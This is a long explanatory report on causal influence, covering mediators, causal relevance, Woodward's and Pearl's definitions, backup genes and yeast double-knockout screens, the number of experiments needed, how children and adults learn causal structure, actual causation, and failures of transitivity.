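In the PKU example, all four combinations of genotype and diet occurred by themselves, so we could see what the genotype does under an ordinary diet by looking at children who ate one.

Pregnancy is different because it is a mediator, a variable on a causal path between X and Y. If we leave it alone, it changes when X does. In the undisturbed model, taking the pill (X = 1) never occurs with an unchanged chance of pregnancy (Z = 0), and not taking it never occurs with Z = −0.5. These combinations occur only if someone intervenes on Z as well as X. The encyclopedia entry specifies that the interventions must be independent of each other, so that each variable held fixed is cut off from its usual causes, including X.

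Researchers may be tempted to hold pregnancy fixed by leaving out the women who get pregnant. This can go wrong even in a perfectly randomised trial. Suppose half the women in a trial are young and would all conceive without the pill, while the other half are older and would not. Out of 10,000, 2 young women and 6 older women would get a clot in a year for unrelated reasons, since the risk rises with age. The pill adds 4 clots and always works, and a pregnancy adds 20. The yearly clots per 10,000 women are then:

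| Women compared | With the pill | Without the pill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women, pregnancy left alone | 8 | 14 | −6 |
| Only those who do not get pregnant | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| All women, everyone fitted with a coil | 8 | 4 | +4 |

The first row gives the total effect, and the last row gives the direct effect, which is exactly the 4 clots that the pill adds. The middle row gives neither, because leaving out pregnant women removes all the young women from the group without the pill but none from the group with it. This compares young and older women on the pill with only older women off it, which makes the pill seem half as harmful as it is.

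In the PKU model, selecting and intervening give the same result because choosing children by their diet does not change the mix of genotypes. When Z is a mediator, selecting on it compares people who reached the same value of Z for different reasons. Selection would have worked here if age had no effect on clots, or if we had also compared women of the same age. But relying on selection requires knowing and measuring whatever affects both pregnancy and clots, whereas giving every woman a coil does not. The European agency's figures compare pill users with women who are not pregnant, so they estimate the direct effect by selection, and their accuracy depends on how well the underlying studies adjusted for age and similar differences.

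I think contexts that only an experimenter can create should count, even if the pill never makes a difference to thrombosis when left to run its course, because people are often considering a second intervention. If a new kind of coil comes into use, or a woman stops having sex with men, the pregnancy route closes and the pill starts to matter. Someone who knew only that the pill had no total effect would wrongly predict that it stays harmless. But if nothing will ever disturb the mediator, the total effect is all anyone needs to decide about the pill.

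### Causal irrelevance and the variables we hold

Galles and Pearl approach the same problem from the negative side, through causal irrelevance. In symbols, their deterministic definition, which covers each background state separately instead of averaging over them, is this. X is causally irrelevant to Y given Z if and only if, for every set W of variables other than X, Y and Z,

Y_{x,z,w}(u) = Y_{x′,z,w}(u) for all u, z, x, x′ and w.

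Z can be any set of variables, including the empty set. The equation compares two settings of X while Z and W stay fixed, and it must hold for every choice of W and all values of the variables.

Galles and Pearl require this for every W because of the model mentioned earlier, in which W copies X and Y depends on whether the two match. If we only held Z fixed and changed X in that model, Y would stay the same, because W would change with X.

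Suppose a staircase lamp has one switch at the bottom (X) and one at the top (W). The lamp's state (Y) is U2 when the switches match and 1 − U2 when they differ. A rod ties the switches together, so that W := X. Flipping the bottom switch now flips both, so they still match and the lamp does not change. By that test alone, the bottom switch would be irrelevant to the lamp. But if we remove the rod and hold the top switch still, every flip of the bottom one changes the lamp. There are four background states, and in each we can leave W alone, hold it at 0 or hold it at 1. X changes Y in eight of these twelve contexts, the eight where we hold W fixed. The argument works for any value that a mismatch produces, as long as it differs from U2 in at least one background state.

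Galles and Pearl count X as causally relevant to Y because X makes a difference in the equation for Y, even though this shows only when W is held constant. The pill model has the same structure, with numbers in place of matching switches. If nothing is held constant, Y is 0 for both values of X. If pregnancy is held at z, Y is 2z for one value of X and 1 + 2z for the other. So the pill is not causally irrelevant to thrombosis, whether Z is empty or contains pregnancy.

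The clause about every W ensures that holding more variables fixed never makes an irrelevant variable relevant. Without it, an experimenter could establish that the pill is irrelevant to thrombosis, then find it relevant after fitting women with coils to prevent pregnancy.

Bonet (2013), in *A Calculus for Causal Relevance*, uses the same definition and proves two results that connect it to the causal graph. First, there is an arrow from X to Y exactly when X stays relevant to Y whatever set of other variables we hold fixed. Second, if X is relevant to Y given Z, there is a directed path from X to Y that avoids Z. The pill stays relevant to thrombosis when we hold pregnancy fixed, so some path must run from the pill to thrombosis without passing through pregnancy. A researcher who knew nothing about clotting proteins could infer from the coil experiment that such a path exists.

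### Woodward and Pearl compared

The list of causal expressions in Galles and Pearl's paper also has entries for direct and indirect causes. X is a direct cause of Y if, for some background state and some values of all the other variables, Y differs between two settings of X. X is an indirect cause if it is a cause but not a direct one. Together with Woodward's definitions, this gives six notions, which give different answers for the three-variable pill model:

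| Notion | Whose | What we hold fixed while changing X | Does the pill qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cause | Woodward | Nothing | No |
| Cause | Galles and Pearl | Nothing | No |
| Direct cause | Both | All other variables | Yes |
| Indirect cause | Galles and Pearl | Nothing, and X must not be a direct cause | No |
| Contributing cause | Woodward | The variables off one path | Yes |
| Causally relevant | Galles and Pearl | Any set of variables, including none | Yes |

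The two accounts agree closely about direct causes but differ more in how they describe everything else. On Galles and Pearl's list, the pill is a direct cause of thrombosis without being a cause of it, which is an odd way to talk. Woodward avoids this by having no plain "cause" on his list. Galles and Pearl's "indirect cause" is odd too, because it excludes anything with a direct arrow. If the routes did not cancel, the pill would still be a direct cause, and therefore not an indirect one, even though part of its effect would go through pregnancy. Woodward's "contributing cause" handles this better because it applies to one path at a time.

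Causal relevance, the opposite of irrelevance, is the broadest notion in the table, and its definition does not mention paths. If X is a total, direct or contributing cause of Y because Y changes in some background state, then X is also causally relevant to Y, since each of those definitions specifies a particular choice of which variables to hold fixed. This is subject to two qualifications, because Woodward requires interventions to be possible and counts a change in the probability distribution of Y, while the deterministic definition requires a change in Y itself in a given background state.

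Woodward, who published a critical notice of Pearl's book *Causality* in 2003, also objects to how Pearl measures effects, as the encyclopedia entry explains. Pearl defines the causal effect of X on Y as the distribution of Y after do(X = x). If Y := aX + U, this is the distribution of ax + U, which mixes the contribution of X with that of U. Woodward prefers the difference between the values of Y under two settings of X, in specified circumstances. In the trial above, Pearl's causal effects would be the risks of 8 and 14 per 10,000, and Woodward's would be the difference of −6. The disagreement seems minor, since anyone who has both risks can subtract them, but specifying the circumstances is useful because they can include a coil, in which case the difference is +4.

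### Two mediators, changed one at a time

The pill shows that X can affect Y along separate paths without being a total cause of Y. With two mediators side by side, the reverse cannot happen, because if changing X alone changes Y, then X also affects Y along at least one path when we hold the other fixed.

Suppose X affects A and B, neither of which affects the other, and Y := f(A, B), with no direct arrow from X to Y. In some background state, switching X from x to x′ changes A from a to a′ and B from b to b′. If X is a total cause, we can choose the state and the switch so that f(a, b) ≠ f(a′, b′). Now change the mediators one at a time:

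f(a, b) → f(a′, b) → f(a′, b′)

The first and last values of Y differ, so at least one of the two steps changes Y.

We could run each step as an experiment. For the step from f(a, b) to f(a′, b), we hold B at b and switch X, so that X affects Y only through A. For the step from f(a′, b) to f(a′, b′), we hold A at a′ and switch X, so that X affects Y only through B. Whichever step changes Y, X changes Y through one mediator with the other held fixed, so X is a contributing cause along that path.

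Sometimes only one of the steps changes the outcome. For example, a button might draw back both bolts on a door that opens only if both are back. The three values are then 0 with both bolts shut, 0 with only the first back, and 1 with both back. If we hold the second bolt shut and press the button, the door stays closed. If we hold the first bolt back and press it, the door opens. We would miss this influence if we held the bolts only at their starting positions, which is why the definitions use "some value" and not "the actual value". In the pill model, with clotting proteins as A and pregnancy as B, the values are 0, 1 and 0, so both steps change the risk and the changes cancel.

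In a graph of this shape, influence as this report defines it and Woodward's contributing cause therefore come to the same thing.

If we hold neither mediator fixed, the stepping argument applies. If we hold one fixed, any change in Y comes through the other. If we hold both fixed, changing X cannot change Y. The stepping argument also works for any number of parallel mediators.

The argument above does not carry over directly when one mediator affects another. Suppose the clotting proteins also made pregnancy less likely. The middle step would then need the proteins to affect clots as if at their new level and pregnancy as if at their old level, and no setting of the proteins does both. We could still hold pregnancy at its old value, but releasing it in the next step would bring in two changes at once, one from the pill and one from the proteins. The argument does not settle whether influence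 and contributing cause always coincide in such graphs.

### When we cannot hold the other variables fixed

All of this assumes that we can hold the other variables fixed. We can do so for pregnancy by using contraceptive coils. It is less clear what follows if we cannot, and the answer depends on the word "when" in Woodward's definition of a direct cause: there must be a possible intervention on X that will change Y *when* one holds all other variables fixed. Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, shows that this condition allows three readings, and finds a fourth in a 2008 paper by Woodward.

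The differences appear if we consider a sugar pill that has no effect on anything and suppose that nobody could hold pregnancy fixed. Baumgartner's test is whether a variable causes itself, which nearly everyone denies. An intervention on X with respect to X is impossible, because nobody can change X without changing X.

| Reading | X is a direct cause of Y if | Sugar pill as a direct cause of thrombosis | X as a cause of itself |
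|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *if* we intervene on X and hold the rest fixed, Y changes | True | True |
| 2 | we can intervene on X, and *if* we hold the rest fixed, Y changes | True | False |
| 3 | we can intervene on X and hold the rest fixed, and Y then changes | False | False |
| 4 | as in reading 3, but the claim has a truth value only if we can do both | No truth value | No truth value |

The first two readings go wrong because, in logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. If nobody can hold pregnancy fixed, then "if we hold pregnancy fixed, the risk changes" is true of any pill, even a sugar pill.

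Baumgartner concludes that Woodward intends the third reading in the 2003 book, since Woodward says there that X can cause Y only if X is manipulable with respect to Y. In the 2008 paper, on whether mental states can cause physical ones, Woodward instead treats a causal claim that involves impossible interventions as ill-defined rather than false. Baumgartner thinks that Woodward changed his theory here without announcing it. The fourth reading has a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, which Baumgartner believes Woodward favours, there is no fact about whether X causes Y in such cases. On the weak version, there may be a fact, but we cannot use interventions to find out what it is.

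Suppose a person's pain cannot change unless their brain state does. If a model includes both, nobody can change the pain while holding the brain state fixed. On the third reading, pain is then not a direct cause of anything else in the model, such as a later brain state. On the fourth, the question of whether pain is a direct cause has no answer. Neither reading shows that pain causes things, as some philosophers hoped Woodward's theory would. Baumgartner argues that no reading does everything that the theory's supporters expect.

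The third reading uncomfortably implies that there is no causal relation when we cannot run the required experiment. The real pill adds to the clotting proteins whether or not anybody can control pregnancy separately. If coils and every other way of holding pregnancy fixed were impossible, it would be strange to conclude that the pill was no longer a direct cause of thrombosis. The fourth reading avoids this problem. It handles self-causation less well, but we could deal with that separately by requiring X and Y to be different variables, a repair that Baumgartner mentions for the first reading.

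None of this arises for Galles and Pearl, because in their models we can intervene on any variables in any combination, whether or not a real process could bring this about. The encyclopedia entry calls this a "setting" intervention. Since we can always set X and hold everything else fixed, the "if" parts of the first two readings and the condition in the fourth are always met. All four readings therefore give the same answer for two different variables.

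## Two genes that back each other up

Geneticists often study a gene by disabling it, or "knocking it out", and looking for what goes wrong, but frequently nothing does. Yeast can survive the loss of any one of more than 80% of its genes, according to *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models*. Some of these genes may do nothing that matters in the laboratory, but others have a backup.

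The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a simple case of this kind in its entry on manipulability. A gene G1 produces a trait P. Another gene, G2, is inactive while G1 is active, but if G1 fails, G2 becomes active and produces the trait instead. Let each variable be 1 if the gene is active or the trait is present, and 0 otherwise:

- G1 := U1
- G2 := 1 − G1
- P := 1 if G1 = 1 or G2 = 1, and 0 otherwise

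U1 is 1 in normal organisms and 0 in those born with a faulty G1. In a normal organism, the possible knockouts have these results:

| Knockout | G1 | G2 | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| G1 only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| G2 only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Knocking out G1 alone does not affect the trait, because G2 takes over. But knocking out G1 while holding G2 inactive removes the trait, so G1 influences P. G2 influences P too, because once G1 is knocked out, the trait is there only if G2 is active. The encyclopedia entry suggests that a geneticist who suspects redundancy vary G1 while holding G2 inactive, then vary G2 while holding G1 inactive.

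G2 is a mediator that hides the effect of G1, much as pregnancy hid the effect of the pill. The pill's effects cancelled only because the numbers happened to match, but here one active gene is enough for the whole trait, so no numbers have to match. G1's influence would also be hidden if G2 were always active (G2 := 1). The last column of the table would stay the same, so someone who looks only at the trait cannot tell whether G2 is always active or turns on only when G1 is inactive.

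### How many contexts there are

The geneticist in this example already suspects G2. A geneticist without that suspicion would have to search for a context in which G1 makes a difference, and the number of contexts grows very fast with the number of variables.

Suppose a model has n variables besides X and Y, each with two values. To test whether X is a direct cause of Y, we hold all of them fixed, which we can do in 2^n ways. To test for influence in general, we also have to try leaving variables free, since holding a mediator fixed can block the influence. That gives three options for each variable, or 3^n combinations. For n = 10, that is 59,049 combinations instead of 1,024. Each combination needs at least two experimental groups, one for each value of X, and the result may also depend on the background state.

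In the worst case, only one of these combinations reveals the influence. Suppose eleven genes are permanently active and any one of them is enough to produce the trait. Knocking out one gene then changes the trait only if we have also knocked out the other ten, which is one combination out of 59,049. A researcher who tried 100 combinations at random would have about a 1 in 590 chance of finding it.

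### Knocking out yeast genes in pairs

Yeast has about 6,000 genes, which form about 18 million pairs and 36 billion triples. Geneticists have built machines that can test the pairs. The machines cross a strain that lacks one gene with thousands of other strains, each lacking a different gene, and measure how well the offspring that lack both genes grow.

An early screen of this kind combined 132 mutations with about 4,700 others. The double mutant was sick or died in about 4,000 of the roughly 650,000 pairs, according to *A semi-supervised learning approach to predict synthetic genetic interactions*. A later screen tested 1,712 genes against 3,885 and found about 170,000 interactions, according to *The Balance of Weak and Strong Interactions in Genetic Networks*.

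Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, extended the search to most of the genome. They made about 23 million double mutants from 5,416 genes. This is more than the 14.7 million possible pairs of genes, partly because they used several mutant versions of many genes. Cells die without essential genes, so for these they used temperature-sensitive mutations, at a temperature where the gene worked imperfectly but well enough to keep the cell alive.

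Costanzo and colleagues counted an interaction when a double mutant grew better or worse than expected from the two single mutants. The expected growth is usually the product of the single mutants' growth relative to normal. If one mutation reduces growth to 80% of normal and another to 90%, the double mutant should grow at 72%. They found about 550,000 negative interactions, where the double mutant grew worse than expected, and about 350,000 positive ones, where it grew better. Essential genes had five times as many interactions as nonessential genes.

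An interaction shows that both genes influence growth. If losing gene A never made a difference, with or without a working gene B, the double mutant would grow as well as the mutant without B. This is what the product rule predicts, so there would be no interaction. But an interaction does not show that the genes back each other up, since each loss may already do harm by itself. The clearest sign of a backup is that both single mutants are healthy but the double mutant dies, which geneticists call synthetic lethality.

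Cancer researchers are interested in such pairs because a tumour's cells may have already lost G1, which is the context where G2's influence shows. A drug that blocks G2 could then kill those cells and spare healthy cells, which still have G1.

Only about 4% of the 23 million double mutants showed an interaction, so a researcher who picked one partner gene at random would usually learn nothing new. The screens also miss any function that three genes share, because the third gene still performs it when the other two are lost. Testing all triples would take more than 1,500 times as many mutants.

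A much smaller share of gene pairs has been tested in human cells. In *Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles*, Billmann, Costanzo and colleagues (2026) tested about 4 million pairs, roughly 2.5% of those possible, and found about 89,000 interactions. When they disabled 17,724 genes one at a time, only 3,941 (22%) significantly changed how well the cells grew. Growing the cells in a poorer medium revealed few others, since the effect depended on the medium for only 38 genes. Some of the remaining genes presumably have backups, and others may matter only in other types of cell or for something other than growth.

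### How many experiments are enough

A famous result seems to make the search much easier. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) proved that log2(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough to find the whole causal graph of N variables if each experiment can randomise any number of them, and that in the worst case no fewer will do. If we can randomise only one variable at a time, we need N − 1. For eleven variables, this is 4 experiments instead of 10, and for 6,000 genes it is 13 instead of 5,999.

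Fewer experiments are needed because each one can test many pairs of variables at once. If an experiment randomises V but not W, any association between them must come from an influence of V on W. If it randomises neither, it can show that they are linked, but not necessarily in which direction. If it randomises both, it gives no information about the link between them. Each pair therefore needs two informative experiments, at least one of which randomises exactly one of the two variables.

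To arrange this, we can number the variables in binary and run one experiment for each digit, randomising every variable that has a 1 in that position. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomises one variable and not the other. Eight variables need three digits and hence three experiments. A fourth experiment, in which we randomise nothing, provides the remaining test for every pair.

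Four experiments can replace separate tests in thousands of contexts because each one covers many contexts at once. If we randomise ten genes across a large population, different organisms get different combinations. But Eberhardt and colleagues also assume unlimited data, no feedback and no hidden common causes. They further assume that variables are statistically independent only where the causal graph implies it, and a backup gene violates that assumption.

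For G1, G2 and P, the theorem implies that two experiments on single genes should be enough. If we randomise G1 in normal organisms, the trait is always present. If we randomise G2, the trait is also always present, because G1 stays active. We would conclude that neither gene influences the trait. But if we randomise both genes together, the trait is missing in a quarter of the organisms, those with both genes inactive. A second experiment that randomises only G1 shows that G1 controls G2. So two experiments are still enough, but the investigator may not know which two to run.

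We also need more data when there are more backups. If we toss a fair coin to decide whether to knock out each of eleven permanently active genes, the trait disappears in only 1 of 2,048 organisms. If we instead knock out each gene with a probability of 90%, the trait disappears in 31% of them. An investigator who expects many backups should therefore knock out nearly all the candidate genes at once, as long as the organism can survive it.

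### Whether people find the right context

People can learn causal structure from data, but more slowly and less accurately than an ideal learner would, according to the review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026). One difficulty is that the best experiment depends on the kind of structure we expect.

Jiang and Lucas (2024), in *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships*, give the example of a child who tests batteries by connecting them to a light. If one good battery is enough to light it, the child should test them one at a time. If the light needs two good batteries, testing them one at a time is useless, because the light stays off whether the battery is good or bad. Searching for a backup gene is like the second case, because knocking out both genes removes the trait, while knocking out either one alone has no effect.

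Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour (2007), in *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions*, tested whether young children can draw conclusions from experiments that hold one variable fixed while changing another. Their toy had a switch and two gears, A and B, which both spun when the switch was on. There were four possible explanations: A pushes B, B pushes A, the switch drives each gear separately, or each gear needs both the switch and the other gear. With the switch off, removing a gear makes no difference because nothing is moving. With the switch on, removing A stops B if A pushes B.

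In the main experiment, 54 children with an average age of about four and a half watched the experimenter take off each gear in turn and flip the switch. They then chose which of three pictures showed how the toy worked, and between 65% and 86% chose correctly, depending on the structure. Another 16 children, who saw the gears but not the switch, did no better than guessing. That was reasonable, because a gear might have been still only because the switch was off. So the children who could see the switch seem to have used its position as well as the movement of the gears.

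Schulz and colleagues also tried the reverse, showing 16 children the picture first and asking which gear would spin by itself. For three of the four structures, half the children predicted both gears correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing.

In these experiments an adult had chosen the informative contexts. To see whether children would find them on their own, the researchers let 40 children play freely with the toy. Six of the 12 who played alone and 22 of the 28 who played in pairs did the necessary test, which was to try each gear by itself with the switch on. But when one gear pushed the other, only 7 of the 18 children who had produced all the evidence chose the right picture, while 10 thought that each gear had its own motor. The gears in this version looked identical, which may have misled them.

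Older children do better. In *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* (2016), children aged 5 to 8 experimented freely on a system of three variables and could identify a causal chain from the age of 6 or 7. Older children also adapt their experiments to what they expect. In *Children's failure to control variables may reflect adaptive decision-making*, children aged 7 to 13 were more likely to test several switches at once if they expected only one to work, and one at a time if they expected many to work.

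None of these tasks required people to find a combination that works when its parts alone do not. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults such a task in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*. A machine responded to certain objects, called "nexioms", and participants had to find out which of four objects were nexioms. For half the participants, any one nexiom turned the machine on. For the other half, the machine turned on only when all the nexioms were on it together, just as a trait disappears only when all the backups are gone.

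One group of 102 adults chose their own tests and decided when to stop. Under the "any" rule, 48 of 51 identified both the objects and the rule. Under the "all" rule, 34 of 51 did, and they needed about 11 tests on average. That is not much better than trying all 16 combinations of the four objects, which would be impractical with ten objects because they allow 1,024 combinations.

The same paper covers six language models from 2025, and all of them did worse with the "all" rule too. GPT-5 solved 22 of 24 problems with the "all" rule and all 24 with the "any" rule, while a weaker DeepSeek model solved 1 with the "all" rule and 11 with the "any" rule.

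Samiei and colleagues also had 102 adults watch tests that someone else had chosen. Under the "all" rule, 45% identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who had chosen the tests, although both groups saw the same results. Another 102 proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% identified the right objects. The researchers conclude that people learn most when they choose a test and then see what it does. But the observers, who took part online, may have paid less attention. The group that proposed its own tests also saw results that did not match the tests they had proposed, which would be confusing.

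### Which gene caused the trait

In a particular normal organism, G1 seems to be the gene that actually caused the trait, because G1 was active and G2 was not. So G2 influences the trait, in the sense that it *can* make a difference to it, without having caused it in that organism.

Without G1 the trait would still have appeared, so we can't identify G1 as an actual cause by asking whether the trait would have been missing without it. The encyclopedia entry gives a similar example, in which one gunman shoots and kills a victim while a second stands by and would have shot if the first had not. The victim would have died either way, but only the first gunman is the killer. If we hold fixed the fact that the second gunman did not shoot, the victim's death depends on whether the first one shoots.

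Halpern and Pearl turned this idea into a formal definition of actual causation, which has an original, an updated and a modified version. The modified one is the simplest. In background state u, X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if and only if:

1. X = x and Y = y both actually occur in u.
2. There are another value x′ of X and a (possibly empty) group W of other variables such that, if we hold W at the values it actually has in u and set X to x′, Y no longer equals y.
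3. No smaller part of the cause meets condition 2 by itself. This matters only if X is a group of variables.

In a normal organism, G1 = 1 and P = 1, so condition 1 holds. Condition 2 holds because the trait disappears if we set G1 to 0 while holding G2 at its actual value, 0. Condition 3 holds because G1 is a single variable. G1 = 1 therefore caused the trait. G2 = 1 fails condition 1, since G2 was inactive. G2 = 0 did not cause the trait either, because activating G2 could never remove it. In an organism born with a faulty G1, G2 = 1 is the cause instead.

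If a single variable is an actual cause, it also influences the effect, because condition 2 describes a context in which changing X changes Y. But a variable can influence another without being an actual cause, because actual causation depends on what happened on a particular occasion.

The versions disagree about cases where two duplicate genes, G1 and G2, are both always active. If we hold G2 at its actual value, 1, removing G1 has no effect, so by the modified version only the two genes together caused the trait, and neither did alone. The original and updated versions also let us hold other variables at values they did not actually have, roughly on the condition that the effect still occurs when the cause does. We can then hold G2 at 0. The trait is present with G1 and missing without it, so G1 was a cause, and by the same reasoning so was G2. The philosopher David Lewis thought that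 our intuitions do not settle whether each of the two is a cause in such cases or only the combination is.

The difference between influence and actual causation also arises in engineering, where a fault tree is a diagram of the failures that can bring a system down. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) uses the example of a lock in Utrecht that lets migrating fish through. Members of the public can watch an underwater camera online and ring a virtual doorbell when they see a fish, and the lock's operator can watch the camera too. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to notice the fish. So the public and the operator back each other up, as the two genes do.

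Engineers call a part relevant if its failure makes the whole system fail in at least one state of the other parts. This is close to influence in some context, and it helps them find weak points before an accident. After an accident, they want to know which failures were responsible. Suppose the electricity, the public and the operator all failed on the same day. Under the original and updated versions of the definition, each failure was a cause. Under the modified version, no single failure was a cause, because repairing any one of them would still have left the lock shut. The electricity and the public together were a cause, and so were the electricity and the operator. The modified version seems more useful for working out what would have opened the lock, and the other two for listing everything that needs fixing.

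Lewis used the word "influence" differently, for a relation between two actual events. In *Causation as Influence* (2000), he says that C influences E if a substantial range of slightly different versions of C would have led to different versions of E, so that whether, when and how E happens depends on whether, when and how C happens. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If she had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at the neck, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference, so Suzy's throw has much more influence than his. But an event with a perfect backup has no influence on the outcome in Lewis's sense. In one of his examples, a neuroscientist would take control of Jones's brain if Jones were about to do something she didn't want, but she never has to. Any change in Jones's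 initial brain state would have led to the same behaviour, so the brain state does not influence the behaviour, though Lewis still counts it as a cause because a chain of influences connects the two. Likewise, G1's activity caused the trait without influencing it in his sense, though G1 does influence the trait in Woodward and Pearl's sense. G2's activity does not occur in a normal organism, so for Lewis it cannot influence anything.

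## A chain with a threshold: influence that does not carry through

Lewis's rule that a chain of influences is enough for causation makes causation between events transitive by definition: if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third. Influence between variables is not always transitive. Galles and Pearl give a small model in which X influences W and W influences Y, but X does not influence Y.

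Their equations would fit a lorry that can carry a one-tonne crate and a two-tonne machine. X is 1 if the crate is on board, U2 is 1 if the machine is, and W is the load in tonnes. A warning lamp at a weighbridge comes on (Y = 1) if the load is more than one tonne:

- X := U1
- W := X + 2 × U2
- Y := 1 if W > 1, and 0 otherwise

| Machine U2 | Crate X | Load W | Lamp Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
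| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Loading the crate always adds a tonne, so X influences W. Setting the load to 2 tonnes instead of 1 always turns the lamp on, so W influences Y. But the crate never changes the lamp, which depends only on the machine. Holding another variable fixed revealed the pill's effect, but it does not help here, because the crate can affect the lamp only through the load. In each of the four background states, we can leave the load alone or hold it at 0, 1, 2 or 3, which makes 20 contexts. Switching X does not change Y in any of them.

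It is not quite right to explain this, as Galles and Pearl do, by saying that X causes only a minor change in W while Y responds only to large ones. Going from 1 to 2 tonnes is as small a step as going from 0 to 1, yet it turns the lamp on. The crate cannot produce that step, because it takes the load only from 0 to 1 or from 2 to 3. If X had a third value, for a crate weighing two tonnes, X would influence the lamp, because the heavier crate would take an empty lorry over the limit.

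Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* that if W = F(X) and Y = G(W), then X causes Y through this chain if and only if G(F(X)) varies with X. Without the machine, F turns the two values of X into 0 and 1, and G gives 0 for both. With the machine, F gives 2 and 3, and G gives 1 for both. F and G each vary, but G(F(X)) is constant in each background state. This is why Woodward's definition of a contributing cause requires a change in Y as well as a chain of direct causes.

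### The dog and the detonator

The best-known example of this kind comes from the philosopher Michael McDermott. A right-handed terrorist is about to press a detonator when a dog bites his right hand, so he presses it with his left, and the bomb explodes. Let D be 1 if the dog bites. P is 0 if the terrorist does not press the detonator, 1 if he presses it with his right hand and 2 if with his left. E is 1 if the bomb explodes. Then P := 1 + D, and E := 1 if P is 1 or 2.

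The bite influences how he presses the button (P), and P influences the explosion, since nothing explodes if P = 0. But the bite makes no difference to the explosion. Hitchcock (2001) calls this a "failure of composition" in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*.

As with the crate, the result depends on which values X can take. Here, no value of D makes P equal 0. Hitchcock considers a version in which the dog might also maul the man so badly that he cannot press anything. The dog's behaviour then influences the explosion. Hitchcock thinks this possibility belongs in the model only if we take it seriously. That seems right, and it means two sensible modellers may disagree about whether the dog influences the explosion.

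Other famous counterexamples to transitivity apply to causation between actual events but not to influence between variables. In one by Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck and ducking saved his life, but it seems wrong to say that the boulder saved his life. Whether the boulder falls still influences whether he survives, since the boulder would kill him if we held him upright.

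### Links that work in different people

In the lorry model, both links work in every background state. Influence can also fail to carry through a chain because no single state has both links working. This can happen even if every variable has only two values.

Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Probability of Root Cause*, use a simplified chain in which an unhealthy diet leads to heart disease, which leads to high blood pressure. They distinguish four possible types of patient with all three conditions. In the first type, neither link works. In the second, only the link from diet to heart disease works, so a better diet would have prevented the heart disease but not the high blood pressure. In the third, only the link from heart disease to blood pressure works, and in the fourth, both do.

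Suppose a population contains only the second and third types. Diet influences heart disease in some people, and heart disease influences blood pressure in others, so the causal graph has an arrow for each link. But diet does not influence anyone's blood pressure. A doctor who followed the arrows back from blood pressure and blamed diet would be wrong in every case.

### Splitting the middle variable

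Galles and Pearl thought that transitivity fails for a deeper reason than the threshold. To show this, they replaced W with four variables, one for each of its values. In the lorry story, W1 is 1 if the load is zero, W2 if it is one tonne, W3 if it is two and W4 if it is three:

- W1 := (1 − X) × (1 − U2)
- W2 := X × (1 − U2)
- W3 := (1 − X) × U2
- W4 := X × U2
- Y := 1 if W3 or W4 is 1 and both W1 and W2 are 0, and 0 otherwise

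They conclude that X has no effect on Y in any background state. That is true if we change X alone, since Y again equals U2. But their definition of causal irrelevance requires that X make no difference to Y whatever else we hold fixed. If a lorry has the machine on board (U2 = 1) and we hold W3 at 0, then W1 and W2 are also 0 and W4 equals X, so Y equals X. X is therefore causally relevant to Y by their definition, and the example refutes transitivity only for total causes.

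The argument also applies different standards to the new variables and to X. Galles and Pearl say that each of the four new variables can affect Y in any state. But if the machine is not on board, none of them can do so alone. W3 and W4 are both 0, and setting either to 1 does not light the lamp, because W1 or W2 is 1. To see that W3 matters in this state, we have to hold W1 and W2 at 0. If that is allowed when we test W3, it should be allowed when we test X.

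The example does work for their probabilistic definition, which holds nothing else fixed when Z is empty. Suppose the crate and the machine are each on board half the time, independently. Setting X to 1 instead of 0 raises the probability that W4 is 1 from 0 to 1/2. Setting W4 to 1 instead of 0 raises the probability that the lamp is on from 1/4 to 1/2. But the probability that the lamp is on is 1/2 whether we set X to 0 or 1.

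If the four variables only describe one load, it makes no sense to hold W3 at 0 while the other three follow their equations, because a lorry with the machine but no crate would then carry a load that is not zero, one, two or three tonnes. It does make sense if the variables stand for four sensors under the weighbridge, each of which responds to one load. An engineer could disconnect the two-tonne sensor, and the crate would then control the lamp whenever the machine was on board. So the example fails either way, because the second model is a faulty version of the first if there is only one load, and X influences Y if there are four sensors.

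Hitchcock faced the same choice with the dog bite. We could represent the button press with two variables, L := D for the left hand and R := 1 − D for the right, with an explosion if either is 1. Holding R at 0 then makes the explosion depend on the bite. Hitchcock rejects this model because it implies that a terrorist who has not been bitten and does not use his right hand would not use his left hand either, though a man who wanted the bomb to go off probably would. He also rejects a version in which not pressing with the right hand causes pressing with the left, because at the moment of pressing these are not two distinct events.

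Lu and colleagues use the equations Y := X1 or X2 and X2 := 1 − X1 to argue that "cause" is not transitive. This is the model of the two genes that back each other up, with the variables renamed. They count X1 as a cause of Y only if changing X1 changes Y with nothing else held fixed, so their example also concerns total causes. The first gene does influence the trait, as the double knockout showed.

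### What an arrow says and what a path says

In a causal graph, an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. That is, in at least one context, changing X changes the value that Y's equation gives. Hitchcock and Bonet draw arrows by this rule, as does Halpern in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*. An equation such as Y := W + 0 × X therefore gives no arrow from X to Y, although X appears in it.

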